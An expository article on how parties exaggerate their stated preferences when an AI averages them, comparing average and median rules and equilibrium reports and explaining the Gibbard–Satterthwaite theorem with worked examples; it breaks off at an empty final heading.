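# Strategic exaggeration of preferences when an AI splits differences between parties

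## What happens when an AI averages what people ask for

Strategic exaggeration means asking for something more extreme than one wants because one expects the decision to fall somewhere in between. Suppose three people want a shared setting at 30, 40 and 50 on a scale from 0 to 100, and an AI sets it at the average of what they ask for. If all three answer truthfully, the setting is 40. But if the first person asks for 0 instead of 30, the average drops to 30, which is the setting that person wanted.

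Each answer counts for a third of the result, so a person has to misstate their preference by 30 to move the result by 10. More generally, among n people, someone who wants the value p gets it by asking for n × p minus the sum of what the others ask for. If that figure is off the scale, the best they can do is ask for the nearest end of the scale. The person who wants 50 could also exaggerate, by asking for 80. If both do it, the AI averages 0, 40 and 80 and gets 40 again, which gives the person who wants 50 a reason to ask for 100. Hitting the target exactly requires knowing what the others will say, but a person who is fairly sure that the average will be too high can expect to do better by lowering their answer a little.

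AI systems average, or could average, people's preferences in several settings. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) point out in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* that developers who train a language model on many people's ratings of its answers are already combining those people's preferences, in a way that is hard to inspect. An AI that runs a building could set one temperature from what each occupant requests, and an AI that drafts a budget could set one spending total from what each department requests. People who cannot agree can also ask a chatbot to choose for them.

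Waterschoot, Tintarev and Barile (2025), in *Consistent Explainers or Unreliable Narrators?*, had four fairly small language models draw up top-ten lists for 1,500 invented groups of four people, using random ratings of 25, 50 or 75 items. Three of the models produced lists closest to those made by adding up the ratings, which gives the same list as averaging because everyone had rated every item. The models' explanations also described averaging more often than any other procedure. But the match was only approximate and got worse as the number of items grew, so the results don't establish that these models simply average.

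Du (2026), in *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?*, tested three newer models on pairs of users whose ratings favoured one option if added up and another if the aim was to protect the less satisfied user. The models picked an option for both users in 93 to 98 percent of cases when the request left open how to trade the two off, but almost always asked first when the users had reserved that decision for themselves. The models differed in which option they chose. Du built the pairs from random numbers and real film ratings, so the users were not in a dispute, but an AI that recommends a settlement to two disputants faces much the same choice of method.

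### The terms, with five people as an example

Averaging looks simpler than it is when three people are spaced evenly around 40, so this example uses five people, who want 5, 15, 25, 65 and 85 on the same scale. The AI again sets one value for all of them. Each is a *party*, a person or group whose preferences the AI takes into account. A party's *ideal point*, or peak, is the outcome it wants most, which is 85 for the fifth party. Its *report* is what it tells the AI it wants, whether or not that is true. The fifth party might report 85 or 100.

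An *aggregation rule* is a fixed procedure that turns all the reports, here five numbers, into one outcome. The *average rule* takes their mean. The truthful reports add up to 195, so the outcome is 39. The *median rule* takes the middle report by size, which is 25. The average is 14 points higher because the two high parties are much further from the median than the two low ones.

Whether a false report helps a party depends on the party's preferences as well as on the rule. Under *single-peaked preferences*, an outcome gets worse for a party the further it moves from the party's ideal point in either direction. The party at 25 therefore prefers 34 to 39, and 20 to 10. The definition doesn't determine how that party ranks 20 against 34, because they are on opposite sides of its peak, and people sometimes mind too little more than too much. Preferences about temperatures and spending totals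 are usually single-peaked. The preferences of a voter who wants a road either built properly or not built at all are not, because the voter likes the middle option, a half-funded road, least.

A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of reports from which no party gains by changing only its own. The five truthful reports are not an equilibrium under the average rule. If the party at 25 reports 0 while everyone else stays honest, the outcome falls from 39 to 34, which is nearer to 25. If only the party at 65 exaggerates, reporting 100, the outcome rises to 46. Equilibria do exist. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Pure Nash Equilibria under the Affine Mechanism* that when the parties' ideal points all differ, every party except at most one reports an end of the scale in equilibrium.

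A rule is *strategyproof* if no party can gain by a false report, whatever the others report. One profitable lie in one situation is enough to fail this standard. The average rule fails, as the drop from 39 to 34 shows. The median rule is strategyproof when preferences are single-peaked. For example, if the party at 85 reports 100, the middle report is still 25.

### Position, intensity and coordination

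In all the false reports so far, a party exaggerates its position by naming an ideal point more extreme than its real one. The AI cannot tell a party that wants 0 from one that wants 25 and says 0.

A party can also exaggerate its *intensity*, or how much it cares about the outcome. Suppose the AI asks each of the five parties for an ideal point and a weight from 1 to 5, then takes the weighted average. All five care equally, and an honest weight is 1. If the party at 85 gives its true ideal point but claims a weight of 5, the outcome rises from 39 to about 59. Lying only about its position could have raised the outcome to at most 42, so asking parties how strongly they feel can give them more room to manipulate the outcome than asking only what they want.

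People also have a reason to exaggerate when they give ratings, even if no one asks them for weights. Say two people are choosing a restaurant and the AI adds up their scores out of ten. One gives the Thai place 6 and the Italian place 5, and the other gives them 4 and 7, so the Italian place wins by 12 to 10. If the first person instead exaggerates their real preference for the Thai place by reporting 10 and 0, the Thai place wins by 14 to 7.

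Parties can also coordinate their reports. If the parties at 65 and 85 both report 100, the outcome rises to 49. Under the average rule, the effects of their lies add up, so the party at 65 raises the outcome by 7 points and the party at 85 by 3, for a total of 10. Under other rules, a group may be able to gain by lying together even when no member could gain by lying alone.

A defence against one kind of exaggeration may not prevent the others, so the choice of defence depends on which kind the designer is worried about. For example, if the AI asks only for ideal points, parties can't overstate a weight, but the AI also can't detect that one party cares a great deal and the other four hardly care at all.

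### Why designers want a compromise at all

Averaging is still common. Li and colleagues list uses including paper reviews, student evaluations of teaching, committee bargaining over figures such as a tax rate, and panels of engineering experts. They argue that many people who average know about the incentive to misreport and accept it because they want outliers to have a voice, want a rule the public can follow, or want the best outcome by a particular measure of welfare.

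The case for giving outliers a voice is strongest where a group splits into two camps. Renault and Trannoy (2003), in *Protecting Minorities through the Average Voting Rule*, consider a community that must divide school funds between Arabic and Hebrew schools, where each voter cares about only one of the two. Under majority voting, taxes from both groups fund only the larger group's schools. Under an average, each minority ballot moves some of the money. They describe a similar system in Ontario and Saskatchewan, where households choose whether their property taxes go to the public school board or to a separate one. The overall split is therefore an average of the households' choices, weighted by the tax each pays. Renault and Trannoy are partly concerned with stability, because a minority that gets nothing from the legitimate procedure has more reason to look for other means.

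In the five-party example, the minority is the two parties at 65 and 85. The average rule gives an outcome of 39, which is closer to their positions than the median rule's 25. Under the average rule, any party can also move the outcome by 1 point by changing its report by 5 points.

The welfare argument for averaging is that the mean minimizes the total squared distance between the outcome and the parties' ideal points. If x is the outcome and p is a party's ideal point, the total is the sum of (x − p)² over all parties. Its slope is twice the sum of the differences x − p, which is zero when x is the mean. Any other outcome raises the total by n times the square of its distance from the mean, where n is the number of parties. The figures for the five parties follow.

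| Outcome | Total squared distance | Total distance | Distance of the worst-off party |
|---|---|---|---|
| 39 (average rule) | 4,720 | 144 | 46 |
| 25 (median rule) | 5,700 | 130 | 60 |

The average minimizes the total squared distance between the outcome and the parties' ideals, while the median minimizes the total plain distance. Squaring treats leaving one party 40 points from its ideal as equally bad as leaving four parties 20 points from theirs. Algebra can't settle whether that weighting is right, but a designer who accepts it has a reason to average, and one who thinks every point of distance should count the same has a reason not to.

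Nor does the algebra help much once the reports are false, because the AI can only minimise distance to what the parties tell it. When the party at 25 reports 0, the AI picks 34, which is the best outcome for the reports it received. Measured against the true ideal points, the total squared distance rises from 4,720 to 4,845. That is a small loss overall, but it does not fall evenly. The party at 85 was already the worst off at 46 points away, and it is now 51 away. A rule chosen partly to protect the minority has moved against it because of one false report from the other side. (It could as easily have gone the other way, had the minority exaggerated first.)

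The English statistician Francis Galton objected to averaging in a 1907 letter to *Nature* about how juries should set damages and committees should set grants. He complained that the average "gives a voting power to 'cranks' in proportion to their crankiness." Karl Pearson quotes the complaint in the *Statistical Investigations* part of his biography, *Life and Letters of Francis Galton*.

A party's effect on the average is the gap between its report and the mean of the other reports, divided by the number of parties. In the five-party example, the party at 85 raises the average from 27.5 to 39, a change of 11.5 points, while the party at 25 lowers it from 42.5 to 39, a change of 3.5. Galton preferred the median, arguing that a majority of voters would reject any other figure as too high or too low. Here, three of the five parties would say that 39 is too high.

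Galton's cranks may well have been sincere, and the influence he resented in them is the same influence that Renault and Trannoy want a minority to have. Strategic exaggeration makes the conflict between these views harder to resolve, because a moderate party can gain a crank's influence just by reporting an extreme number.

Galton's data show how accurate averaging can be when nobody has a motive to exaggerate. In *Statistical Investigations*, Pearson describes a contest at a Plymouth livestock show to guess the weight of an ox after slaughter and dressing. Galton examined 787 of the entries. The ox weighed 1,198 pounds, the median guess was 1,207 and the mean was 1,197. The contest doesn't show a designer which compromise is fair in a dispute over a thermostat, because there is no true setting to compare the average with. The competitors also had a different incentive, since they could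 win a prize for guessing well but would have gained nothing by shifting the average.

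## Working out how far parties will exaggerate under an average

To predict what parties will report under the average rule, a designer can start with one party and hold everyone else's reports fixed. If there are n parties and the other reports sum to S, a party that wants the average to be p needs to report n × p − S, because the total is then n × p.

The report that would bring the average to a party's ideal point often falls outside the scale. On a scale from 0 to 100, with n parties and the others' reports summing to S, a party can move the outcome no lower than S/n, by reporting 0, and no higher than (S + 100)/n, by reporting 100. This range is 100/n points wide, or 20 points with five parties. A party whose ideal point lies within the range can get exactly that outcome. If its ideal point is below the range, it does best to report 0, and if above, 100. Game theorists call the report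 that serves a party best, given the others' reports, its *best reply*. The calculation assumes only that preferences are single-peaked.

In the running example, the ideal points are 5, 15, 25, 65 and 85. If the others report truthfully, their reports add up to 170 for the party at 25, so it can move the average only between 34 and 54, and its best reply is 0. For the party at 65, the others' reports add up to 130, so it can move the average only between 26 and 46, and its best reply is 100. The other three parties' ideal points also lie outside the ranges they can reach. Each of the five can move the average so little that its best reply is an end of the scale rather than a slight exaggeration.

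### Why the reports escalate

Suppose two parties want 40 and 60 and can report any number. If both are honest, the outcome is 50. The party at 40 does better by reporting 20, which brings the outcome down to 40. The party at 60 responds by reporting 100, which brings it up to 60. The party at 40 then needs to report −20, and the party at 60 needs to report 140. From then on, each party's report is 40 points more extreme than its last, and the outcome alternates between 40 and 60. The escalation can't settle, because each party stops only when the average equals what it wants, and the average can't equal both 40 and 60.

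*Rational exaggeration and counter-exaggeration in information aggregation games* (Rausser, Simon and Zhao, 2015) separates two motives in this process. In one of its examples, members of a faculty committee each investigate one aspect of a job candidate, such as research or teaching, and the chair averages their ratings. The members agree that the result should reflect the candidate's merit, but everyone knows that some lean towards the candidate and others against.

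In Rausser and colleagues' model, a committee member shifts their rating by the amount they want to move the average times the number of members, plus the total they expect the others to take off. In a committee of five, a member who wants the average to be 1 point above the truth adds 5 points if the others are honest. If the member expects a hostile colleague to understate by 5, they add 10. Rausser and colleagues call the first 5 points exaggeration and the second 5 counter-exaggeration. They quote similar advice from an online reputation company, which tells businesses to answer false reviews by collecting an overwhelming majority of good ones.

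Rausser and colleagues prove that if members can report any number, the game has no equilibrium in which each follows a definite reporting strategy. A limit at one end of the scale is enough to restore one, but it favors whoever wants to move the outcome toward the other end. Suppose the five parties in the running example are departments asking for money, with a floor of 0 and no ceiling. The party at 85 reports 425, the other four report 0, and the outcome is 85. None of the four can lower it, because none can report less than 0. In the committee model, too, a floor without an effective ceiling gives the member with the strongest upward leaning the result they want on average.

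### Where the escalation stops

With limits at both ends, the reports of the parties at 40 and 60 stop at 0 and 100, because neither party can exaggerate further or gain by exaggerating less. Li and colleagues show that, for any number of parties, there is at least one set of reports that no party would gain by changing alone. They assume that each party wants to minimise the squared distance between the outcome and its ideal point. Their proof uses a *potential function*, a single quantity that falls whenever one party changes its report to its own benefit.

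For the average rule the potential is

φ = m² − (2/n) × (p₁r₁ + p₂r₂ + … + pₙrₙ)

where m is the average of the reports, and each product multiplies a party's ideal point by its report. To see why this works, expand the squared distance for party i, which is (m − pᵢ)² = m² − 2pᵢm + pᵢ². If party i changes only its own report, the first term changes as m² does and the second changes by −(2/n) × pᵢ times the change in the report. The potential changes by exactly the same amount, since the products for the other parties stay put.

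The running example confirms this. When the party at 25 lowers its report from 25 to 0, the outcome falls from 39 to 34. The party's squared distance falls by 115, from 196 to 81, and the potential also falls by 115, from −3,409 to −3,524.

The reports come from a closed, bounded range, so the potential has a minimum. At that minimum, no party can gain by changing its report alone, because a gain would lower the potential further, so an equilibrium exists. The potential is also convex (bowl-shaped), so any set of reports from which no single change lowers the potential must minimize it. Every equilibrium is therefore a minimum of the potential, and a game has either one equilibrium or infinitely many.

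Nearly all the equilibrium reports are extreme because a party will report a number strictly between 0 and 100 only if the outcome is already at its ideal point. Otherwise, it could change its report slightly and move the outcome closer to that point. The outcome can't match two different ideal points, so among parties whose ideal points differ, at most one will report a number inside the scale. Even that party will usually have misreported its ideal point.

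Something like this pattern appears in France, where firms pay a training tax and choose which schools and training programmes receive it. Renault and Trannoy (2011), in *Assessing the Extent of Strategic Manipulation*, point out that a firm could divide its payment but typically gives it all to one institution, especially if the firm is small. They consider this consistent with the theory, though a small firm may deal with only one school or may not think dividing the payment is worth the trouble.

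Parties don't need to know each other's ideal points to reach an equilibrium, as long as they can see the latest reports and take turns revising their own. If the five parties in the running example start honest and revise in order from lowest to highest, the outcome goes from 39 to 38, 35, 30, 37 and then 40, where it stays. An AI that showed everyone the reports and invited revisions would help the parties find their best exaggerations. If it closed the process after three revisions, it would set the value at 30, and the order of revision would have affected the result more than the size of the disagreement.

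### Finding the equilibrium by hand

Li and colleagues show that on one dimension every equilibrium has a cutoff. Parties with ideal points below the cutoff report 0, and parties above it report 100. Any party exactly at the cutoff reports whatever brings the outcome to that point. To find the cutoff, they try each ideal point, the midpoint between each neighbouring pair, and the two ends of the scale. They work out the reports for each candidate cutoff and keep the set of reports with the lowest potential.

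In the running example, a cutoff of 45 gives reports of 0, 0, 0, 100 and 100, and a potential of −4,400. With a cutoff of 20, three parties would report 100 and the potential would be −3,400. With a cutoff of 75, only one party would report 100 and the potential would be −3,000. A cutoff of 25 fails because the party at 25 would have to report −75. The best candidate is 45 because it has the lowest potential, so the equilibrium outcome is 40.

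With equal weights there is a quicker method, equivalent to a formula that Renault and Trannoy give:

1. Put the parties in order from the highest ideal point to the lowest, and begin with every report at 0.
2. Go down the list, changing one report at a time to 100, for as long as the next party's ideal point is above the current outcome.
3. If the last change took the outcome past that party's own ideal point, lower its report until the outcome is back there.

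Of the five parties, the one at 85 switches first, and the outcome becomes 20. The party at 65 wants more than 20, so it switches as well and the outcome becomes 40. The party at 25 wants less than 40, so the process ends.

Renault and Trannoy prove that the equilibrium outcome is unique for any single-peaked preferences, so a designer can use this method without assuming squared distances. This outcome equals the median of the ideal points and some fixed extra values, which means a designer can reach it without any exaggeration.

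### When parties don't know what the others want

So far each party has known the others' ideal points or at least seen their reports. In many applications, though, the AI collects reports privately and only once. Li and colleagues also analyse this case, assuming that each party knows its own ideal point and the probability distribution of the others'. The best reply has the same form, except that the party subtracts the sum of the reports it *expects* from the others instead of the actual sum.

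This version does depend on parties minimising expected squared distance. Such a party wants the average of the possible outcomes to land on its ideal point, but one that weighs large misses differently might aim elsewhere.

Suppose the parties' ideal points are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100. By symmetry, a party expects each of the other reports to average 50. With five parties, a party whose ideal point is p therefore reports 5 × p − 200, cut off at the ends of the scale. A party that wants 40 or less reports 0, and one that wants 60 or more reports 100. Between 40 and 60, each extra point of preference adds 5 points to the report. With two parties the formula is 2 × p − 50, and only parties that want 25 or less, or 75 or more, report 0 or 100.

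In this example, the chance that a party reports an extreme is 1 − 1/n, where n is the number of parties. That is 50 percent with two parties, 80 percent with five and 99 percent with a hundred. If the parties have unequal weights, those with less weight exaggerate more. A party with a tenth of the total weight moves its report 10 points for each one-point change in what it wants, until the report reaches an end of the scale.

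Uncertainty about the others therefore doesn't make parties honest. It makes their exaggeration less accurate, and sometimes that hurts them.

### Four cases

The table compares the two versions of the model in four cases, all on a scale from 0 to 100. The last column assumes that the parties hold the beliefs just described, with every ideal point equally likely.

| Ideal points | Outcome if all are honest | Equilibrium reports if ideal points are known | Outcome if ideal points are known | Outcome if ideal points are private |
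|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 and 60 | 50 | 0 and 100 | 50 | 50 |
| 60 and 90 | 75 | 20 and 100 | 60 | 85 |
| 5, 15, 25, 65 and 85 | 39 | 0, 0, 0, 100 and 100 | 40 | 40 |
| Four at 40 and one at 100 | 52 | 100 from the party at 100, and reports that add up to 100 from the other four | 40 | 20 |

If the parties' true preferences are 40 and 60, they report 0 and 100, each 40 points from the truth. The average is 50, the same as if both had been honest, so neither gains anything. Both still have to exaggerate, because if the party at 40 reported honestly while the other kept reporting 100, the outcome would rise to 70.

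When two parties want 60 and 90 on a scale from 0 to 100 and both exaggerate, the party at 60 gets exactly what it wants, and the party at 90 ends up 30 points away instead of the 15 it would be if both were honest. The scale restricts the party at 90 more, since it can overstate by only 10 points while the party at 60 can understate by up to 60. Changing the maximum can change the winner even if the parties' preferences stay the same. If reports could go up to 200, the party at 60 would report 0, the party at 90 would report 180, and the outcome would be 90. With a maximum of 150, the outcome would be 75, the honest average.

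More generally, when two equally weighted parties know each other's ideal points, the equilibrium outcome is the centre of the scale if those points lie on opposite sides of it. If both lie on the same side, the outcome is the ideal point nearer the centre. The end points of the scale set its centre, so they partly determine the settlement even when a designer chooses them for convenience.

When ideal points are private, the advantage can go the other way. The party at 60 expects the other side to report 50 on average, so it reports 70. The other party reports 100, and the outcome is 85. The party at 60 exaggerated in the wrong direction, and would have done better with an honest report, which would have made the outcome 80.

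In the running example, exaggeration raises the outcome by only 1 point, from 39 to 40, but the change is small by luck. If the two high parties wanted 45 each instead of 65 and 85, the honest average would be 27, and the equilibrium reports would still be 0, 0, 0, 100 and 100. The same reports could come from three parties at 0 and two at 40, whose honest average is 16, or from three at 40 and two at 100, whose honest average is 64. The AI can't tell from the reports which of these groups it has.

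Exaggeration has therefore erased nearly everything the AI could have learned about this group, even though it barely changed the outcome. The reports show only which side of 40 each party is on. In the committee model, Rausser and colleagues attribute the loss of information to the limits of the scale. If everyone can predict that a member adds 5 points, they can subtract the 5 and recover the member's honest rating. They can't do that when different honest ratings are all reported as the maximum.

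**Four at 40 and one at 100.** The four parties gain 12 points each, and the party at 100 loses 12. That party is already at the end of the scale, so it has no exaggeration left to answer with. The average rule's usual appeal is that it gives an outlier some influence, but here the equilibrium outcome is 40, exactly what the median rule would have given. (In the running example the minority keeps more of its influence, since the median would be 25.)

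The four parties share an ideal point, so the rule that at most one party reports a number inside the scale doesn't apply to them, and there are infinitely many equilibria. For example, each could report 25, or one could report 100 and the others 0. If they all revise at the same moment, they may never settle on an equilibrium. When all four report 0, the outcome is 20, and each does best by switching to 100. If they all switch, the outcome becomes 100, and each does best by switching back to 0.

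If their ideal points are private, each of the four reports 0 to counter the high reports it expects, and the outcome is 20. Compared with honest reporting, this leaves the four 20 points from what they want instead of 12, and the party at 100 is 80 points away instead of 48. All five would have preferred that everyone report honestly. The four exaggerate this much because they mistakenly believe that opinions are spread evenly over the scale. If they had known that most parties wanted about 40, they would have exaggerated less.

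In Rausser and colleagues' model, members do better when the limits are less likely to cut off their reports. When the limits are symmetric, the members with the strongest leanings in either direction do worst. In the four cases, too, the parties that can lose heavily are those near an end of the scale, as the party at 90 and the party at 100 do when ideal points are known. A party near an end can still gain, as the party at 85 does by 1 point in the running example.

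### How far the outcome can drift in a large group

A designer may not have a list of ideal points. For large populations, Renault and Trannoy instead use a curve that gives the share of people who want more than each possible value. On a scale from 0 to 100, when everyone has equal weight, the equilibrium outcome is the value y for which y percent of people want more than y. If 40 percent of people want more than 40, those people report 100, the rest report 0, and the average is 40. In a large group, no single person's report can noticeably change the average.

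This condition limits how far the outcome can be from the average of what people want. Put the scale between 0 and 1, and call the true average μ. The average equals the area under the curve of shares. The curve never rises as one moves along the scale, and it passes through height y at the point y. To the left of that point its height is therefore between y and 1, and to the right it is between 0 and y. Adding the smallest and largest possible areas gives

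y² ≤ μ ≤ 2y − y²

Solving for y gives the limits that Renault and Trannoy report:

1 − √(1 − μ) ≤ y ≤ √μ

They derive similar limits for majority voting, in which the outcome is the median. The ranges, converted to a scale from 0 to 100, are as follows.

| True average | Possible outcomes under the average rule | Possible outcomes under the median rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 to 32 | 0 to 20 |
| 25 | 13 to 50 | 0 to 50 |
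| 50 | 29 to 71 | 0 to 100 |

When the true average is between 25 and 75, the range of possible outcomes under the average rule lies inside the range under the median rule. Someone who wants the outcome to stay close to the true average, and knows nothing else about the group, therefore has some reason to prefer the average rule, even though people will exaggerate. Closer to the ends of the scale, the comparison is less clear because each rule can produce outcomes that the other can't.

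Renault and Trannoy put the largest possible gap between the true average and the outcome at about 21 points, when the true average is 50. Their own limits allow a slightly larger gap. If half the population wants 0 and half wants 50, the true average is 25. Everyone who wants 50 reports 100 and everyone else reports 0, so the outcome is 50, which is 25 points above the true average.

The people in the middle of the scale win in that example because they have more room to exaggerate. People who want 0 can't ask for less, but people who want 50 can ask for 100. The same thing happens to a lesser degree whenever steadily fewer people want each higher value. For example, if the number of people falls in a straight line from its peak at 0 to nothing at 100, the true average is 33 and the outcome is 38.

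The ranges cover all possible populations, so they don't show which rule does better in a particular one. Renault and Trannoy give an example with a true average of 28, in which 60 percent of people have preferences spread evenly between 0 and 40 and the other 40 percent all want 40. The average rule gives 40, and the median gives about 33, which is closer to the true average.

An AI that has collected exaggerated reports knows the outcome but not the true average, so it can use the version of the inequality with μ in the middle. If the outcome is 40, the true average could be anywhere from 16 to 64, the same range as in the running example. The argument holds for five people as well as for a large population, provided that they have reached equilibrium. People may exaggerate much less than they would at equilibrium. Renault and Trannoy note that participants in an early experiment misreported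 only moderately.

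## What no rule can achieve: the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

Since averaging rewards exaggeration, a designer might look for a rule that never rewards a false report. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem limits what they can find. It applies to rules that take each party's ranking of the options and choose one option without using chance. If at least three options can win under such a rule, and the rule is strategyproof whatever rankings the parties truly hold, then it is a dictatorship, meaning that the same party always gets its favourite among the options that can win.

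Michael Dummett and Robin Farquharson suspected in 1961 that every voting procedure sometimes rewards an insincere vote, but they proved something similar only for majority games, according to Vlek's (2009) lecture slides, *Allan Gibbard*. The philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite proved the theorem independently, in papers of 1973 and 1975. In *Social Choice Theory in HOL*, Nipkow (2009) derived it in a formal system that lets a computer check each step. Nobody seriously disputes that the theorem is true, but people disagree about how much it matters.

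### A false ranking that pays

The Borda count combines rankings by assigning points to each position. With four options, each party's first choice gets 3 points, its second 2, its third 1 and its last 0, and the option with the most points wins. Suppose three colleagues ask an AI to choose a city for a meeting this way.

| Party | First | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Athens | Berlin | Cairo | Delhi |
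| Ben | Berlin | Athens | Cairo | Delhi |
| Carla | Cairo | Berlin | Athens | Delhi |

If all three are honest, Berlin wins with 7 points, ahead of Athens with 6 and Cairo with 5. But if Ana pretends to dislike Berlin and reports Athens, Delhi, Cairo, Berlin, then Berlin drops to 5 points and Athens, her first choice, wins with 6.

She has to choose her lie carefully. If she had ranked Cairo second instead of Delhi, Athens and Cairo would have tied on 6 points, and she might have ended up in Cairo, which she likes less than Berlin.

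If the designer replaces the Borda count with another rule that doesn't use chance, then by the theorem the new rule will also reward some false ranking in some situation, unless it has a dictator or only one or two options can ever win.

### What happens without each condition

The theorem requires that at least three options can win because majority voting between two options is strategyproof. A party that votes for the option it likes less can only help that option. The condition concerns how many outcomes can occur, not how many the parties rank. An AI could read everyone's ranking of ten temperatures and still be strategyproof if it always chose between 19 and 22 degrees by majority. But then nobody can get the other eight temperatures, and whoever picked the two finalists has made much of the decision. A rule that always sets 20 degrees is also strategyproof, because the rankings don't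 affect the result.

The theorem also assumes that parties may hold any ranking. On a scale from 0 to 100, that includes preferring both ends to the middle. Suppose three parties use the median rule to choose between no funding, half funding and full funding for a road. One reports none and another reports half. The third wants full funding but would rather have no road than half a road. If it reports honestly, the median is half funding, its worst outcome, so it does better by reporting none, which moves the median to none. Single-peaked preferences exclude such rankings, so the theorem doesn't apply to the median rule when every party's preferences are single-peaked.

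If the rule may use chance, some non-dictatorial rules are strategyproof. Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, gives the example of drawing two options from a hat and choosing the one that a majority of the parties rank higher. A false ranking matters only if it reverses the two options drawn, and then it can only hurt the party that lied. But the draw may produce two options that everyone dislikes, even when all the parties agree on a third.

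Gibbard proved that every strategyproof way of using chance to combine rankings amounts to a lottery over rules that each either give only one party any influence or allow only two fixed options to win. He concluded that strategyproofness is available "only in systems which are otherwise grossly defective."

Allowing a rule to declare ties doesn't avoid the problem either. Gibbard argued that it makes no sense to ask whether parties can manipulate such a rule until someone specifies how it breaks ties. If it breaks them by lot, it is a rule that uses chance.

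Finally, a dictatorship meets all the other conditions. An AI that collects everyone's ranking but always does what the account owner ranked first gives nobody a reason to lie. The owner gets their first choice by being honest, and the others can't affect the outcome. The theorem doesn't assume that the rule treats the parties equally, so a designer can't escape it by giving some parties more weight than others.

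### Why the theorem is true

Reny (2001), in *Arrow's theorem and the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem*, gives a short proof that only requires tracking how rankings change. If no party ranks two options equally, three facts hold for any strategyproof rule under which each of three or more options can win.

1. *The winner keeps winning unless some option overtakes it in a party's ranking.* Suppose a wins, one party changes its ranking without moving anything from below a to above it, and the winner becomes b. If b was above a in the old ranking, a party that truly held the old ranking would gain by reporting the new one. If b was below a, it is still below a in the new ranking, so a party that truly held the new ranking would gain by reporting the old one. Either way there is a profitable lie, which contradicts the assumption. If several parties change their rankings, the same argument applies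 to each in turn.
2. *If every party ranks a first, a wins.* Some set of rankings makes a win. Moving a to the top of each ranking and then rearranging the rest never lets another option overtake it.
3. *If a party swaps two neighbouring options, the winner can change only from the one that moved down to the one that moved up.* By the first fact, the old winner must have moved down. Undoing the swap would unseat the new winner, so the new winner must have moved up.

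Now choose any two options, a and b, and start with every party ranking a first and b last, so that a wins. Go through the parties in order, moving b up one place at a time to the top of each ranking. By the end, every party ranks b first, so b wins. By the third fact, the winner can only have changed from a to b when b passed a in some party's ranking. Call that party the pivot.

The table shows the rankings just before and just after that moment, followed by four more sets of rankings. The dots stand for any options not named.

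| Line | Parties before the pivot | Pivot | Parties after the pivot | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | b, a, … | a, b, … | a, …, b | a |
| 2 | b, a, … | b, a, … | a, …, b | b |
| 3 | b, …, a | b, a, … | …, a, b | b |
| 4 | b, …, a | a, b, … | …, a, b | a |
| 5 | c, …, b, a | a, c, b, … | c, …, a, b | a |
| 6 | c, …, b, a | a, c, b, … | c, …, b, a | a |

In line 3, every party except the pivot has moved a down. Nothing has overtaken b, so b still wins.

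Line 4 differs from line 3 only in that the pivot has swapped a and b, so the winner is one of those two. If b won in line 4, b would also win in line 1, because nothing overtakes b when the rankings change from line 4 to line 1. But a wins in line 1, so a also wins in line 4.

Line 5 brings in a third option, c. Each party has the same options above a as before, so a still wins.

In line 6, the parties after the pivot have swapped a and b, so the winner must again be a or b. Every party now ranks c above b. If b won, it would still win after c moved to the top of every ranking, because c would not overtake b. But everyone would then rank c first, which contradicts the second fact, so a wins.

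The pivot now ranks a first, everyone else ranks a last, and a wins. However the other parties change their rankings, no option can move from below a to above it, so a wins whenever the pivot ranks it first.

The same argument works for every option, so each option has a party that can impose it. These must all be the same party, because two different parties could insist on different options at the same time. That party can impose any option, which makes it a dictator. With only two options there would be no c, and the proof would stop at line 4.

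Ninjbat (2018) gives a different proof in *A Missing Proof of The Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem*. He calls a group decisive if any option that all its members rank first is sure to win. By the second fact, the group of all parties is decisive. Ninjbat proves that every decisive group of two or more contains a smaller decisive group, so repeating the step eventually leaves a decisive group of one.

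### Why asking for numbers doesn't help

Gibbard's main result in his 1973 paper also applies if the AI asks for ratings, or for a number on a scale, instead of a ranking. It covers all *game forms*, his term for procedures without chance in which the outcome depends on what each participant does. If at least three outcomes are possible, and every party always has a report that serves it at least as well as any other, whatever the others do, then there is one party that can force any of the possible outcomes.

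Vlek explains that a participant's move can be a complete plan for what to do in each situation. The theorem therefore also applies to an AI that interviews the parties over several rounds, as long as chance plays no part. It doesn't require a definition of an honest report, which is useful when parties explain what they want in their own words. The theorem shows that a party's best move will sometimes depend on what the others do.

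The result for ratings follows from the one for rankings. Suppose an AI collects scores out of ten, and each party has a set of scores that is best for it whatever the others give. A program could then take each party's ranking and fill in the best scores for it. Nobody could gain by giving the program a false ranking, because it already fills in the best scores for the true one. The program and the AI together are therefore a strategyproof ranking rule, so if three or more outcomes are possible, there is a dictator. Gibbard built the same kind of ranking rule, but completed his proof with Arrow's theorem, a related result about combining individual rankings into a collective one.

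If the AI in the earlier example adds up scores for only two restaurants, a person does best by giving 10 to the one they prefer and 0 to the other, whatever other people report.

With three restaurants, the same person has to guess the others' scores. Suppose the person likes the Thai restaurant best, the Italian second and the Mexican least. If the others' scores add up to 10 for Thai, 12 for Italian and 5 for Mexican, the person should give Thai 10 and Italian 0, so that Thai wins by 20 to 12. If the others' totals are 0, 5 and 14, Thai can't win, and the person has to give Italian 10 so that it beats Mexican by 15 to 14. In the first case, a 10 for Italian would have made it beat Thai by at least 22 to 20, so no set of scores is best in both cases.

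A chatbot whose answers vary from one run to the next uses chance. Gibbard (1978), in *Straightforwardness of Game Forms with Lotteries as Outcomes*, extends the analysis to procedures that use chance and let each party choose from a finite list of reports of any kind. If every party always has a best report, the procedure again works like a random choice among rules that either give one party all the influence or allow only two outcomes.

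### Four ways out

A designer who wants to avoid both a dictator and a choice between only two fixed outcomes can give up one of the theorem's other conditions or change what the parties stand to gain or lose.

- Restrict the preferences: if every party's preferences are single-peaked, the median rule is strategyproof and has no dictator.
- Use chance: if the AI draws one party at random and carries out its report, no party can gain by lying.
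- Use payments: if parties pay for the effect their reports have on others, exaggerating can cost them more than it gains them.
- Accept a small gain from lying: a designer can use a rule that is not strategyproof but limits how much a false report can gain.

### How much the theorem matters in practice

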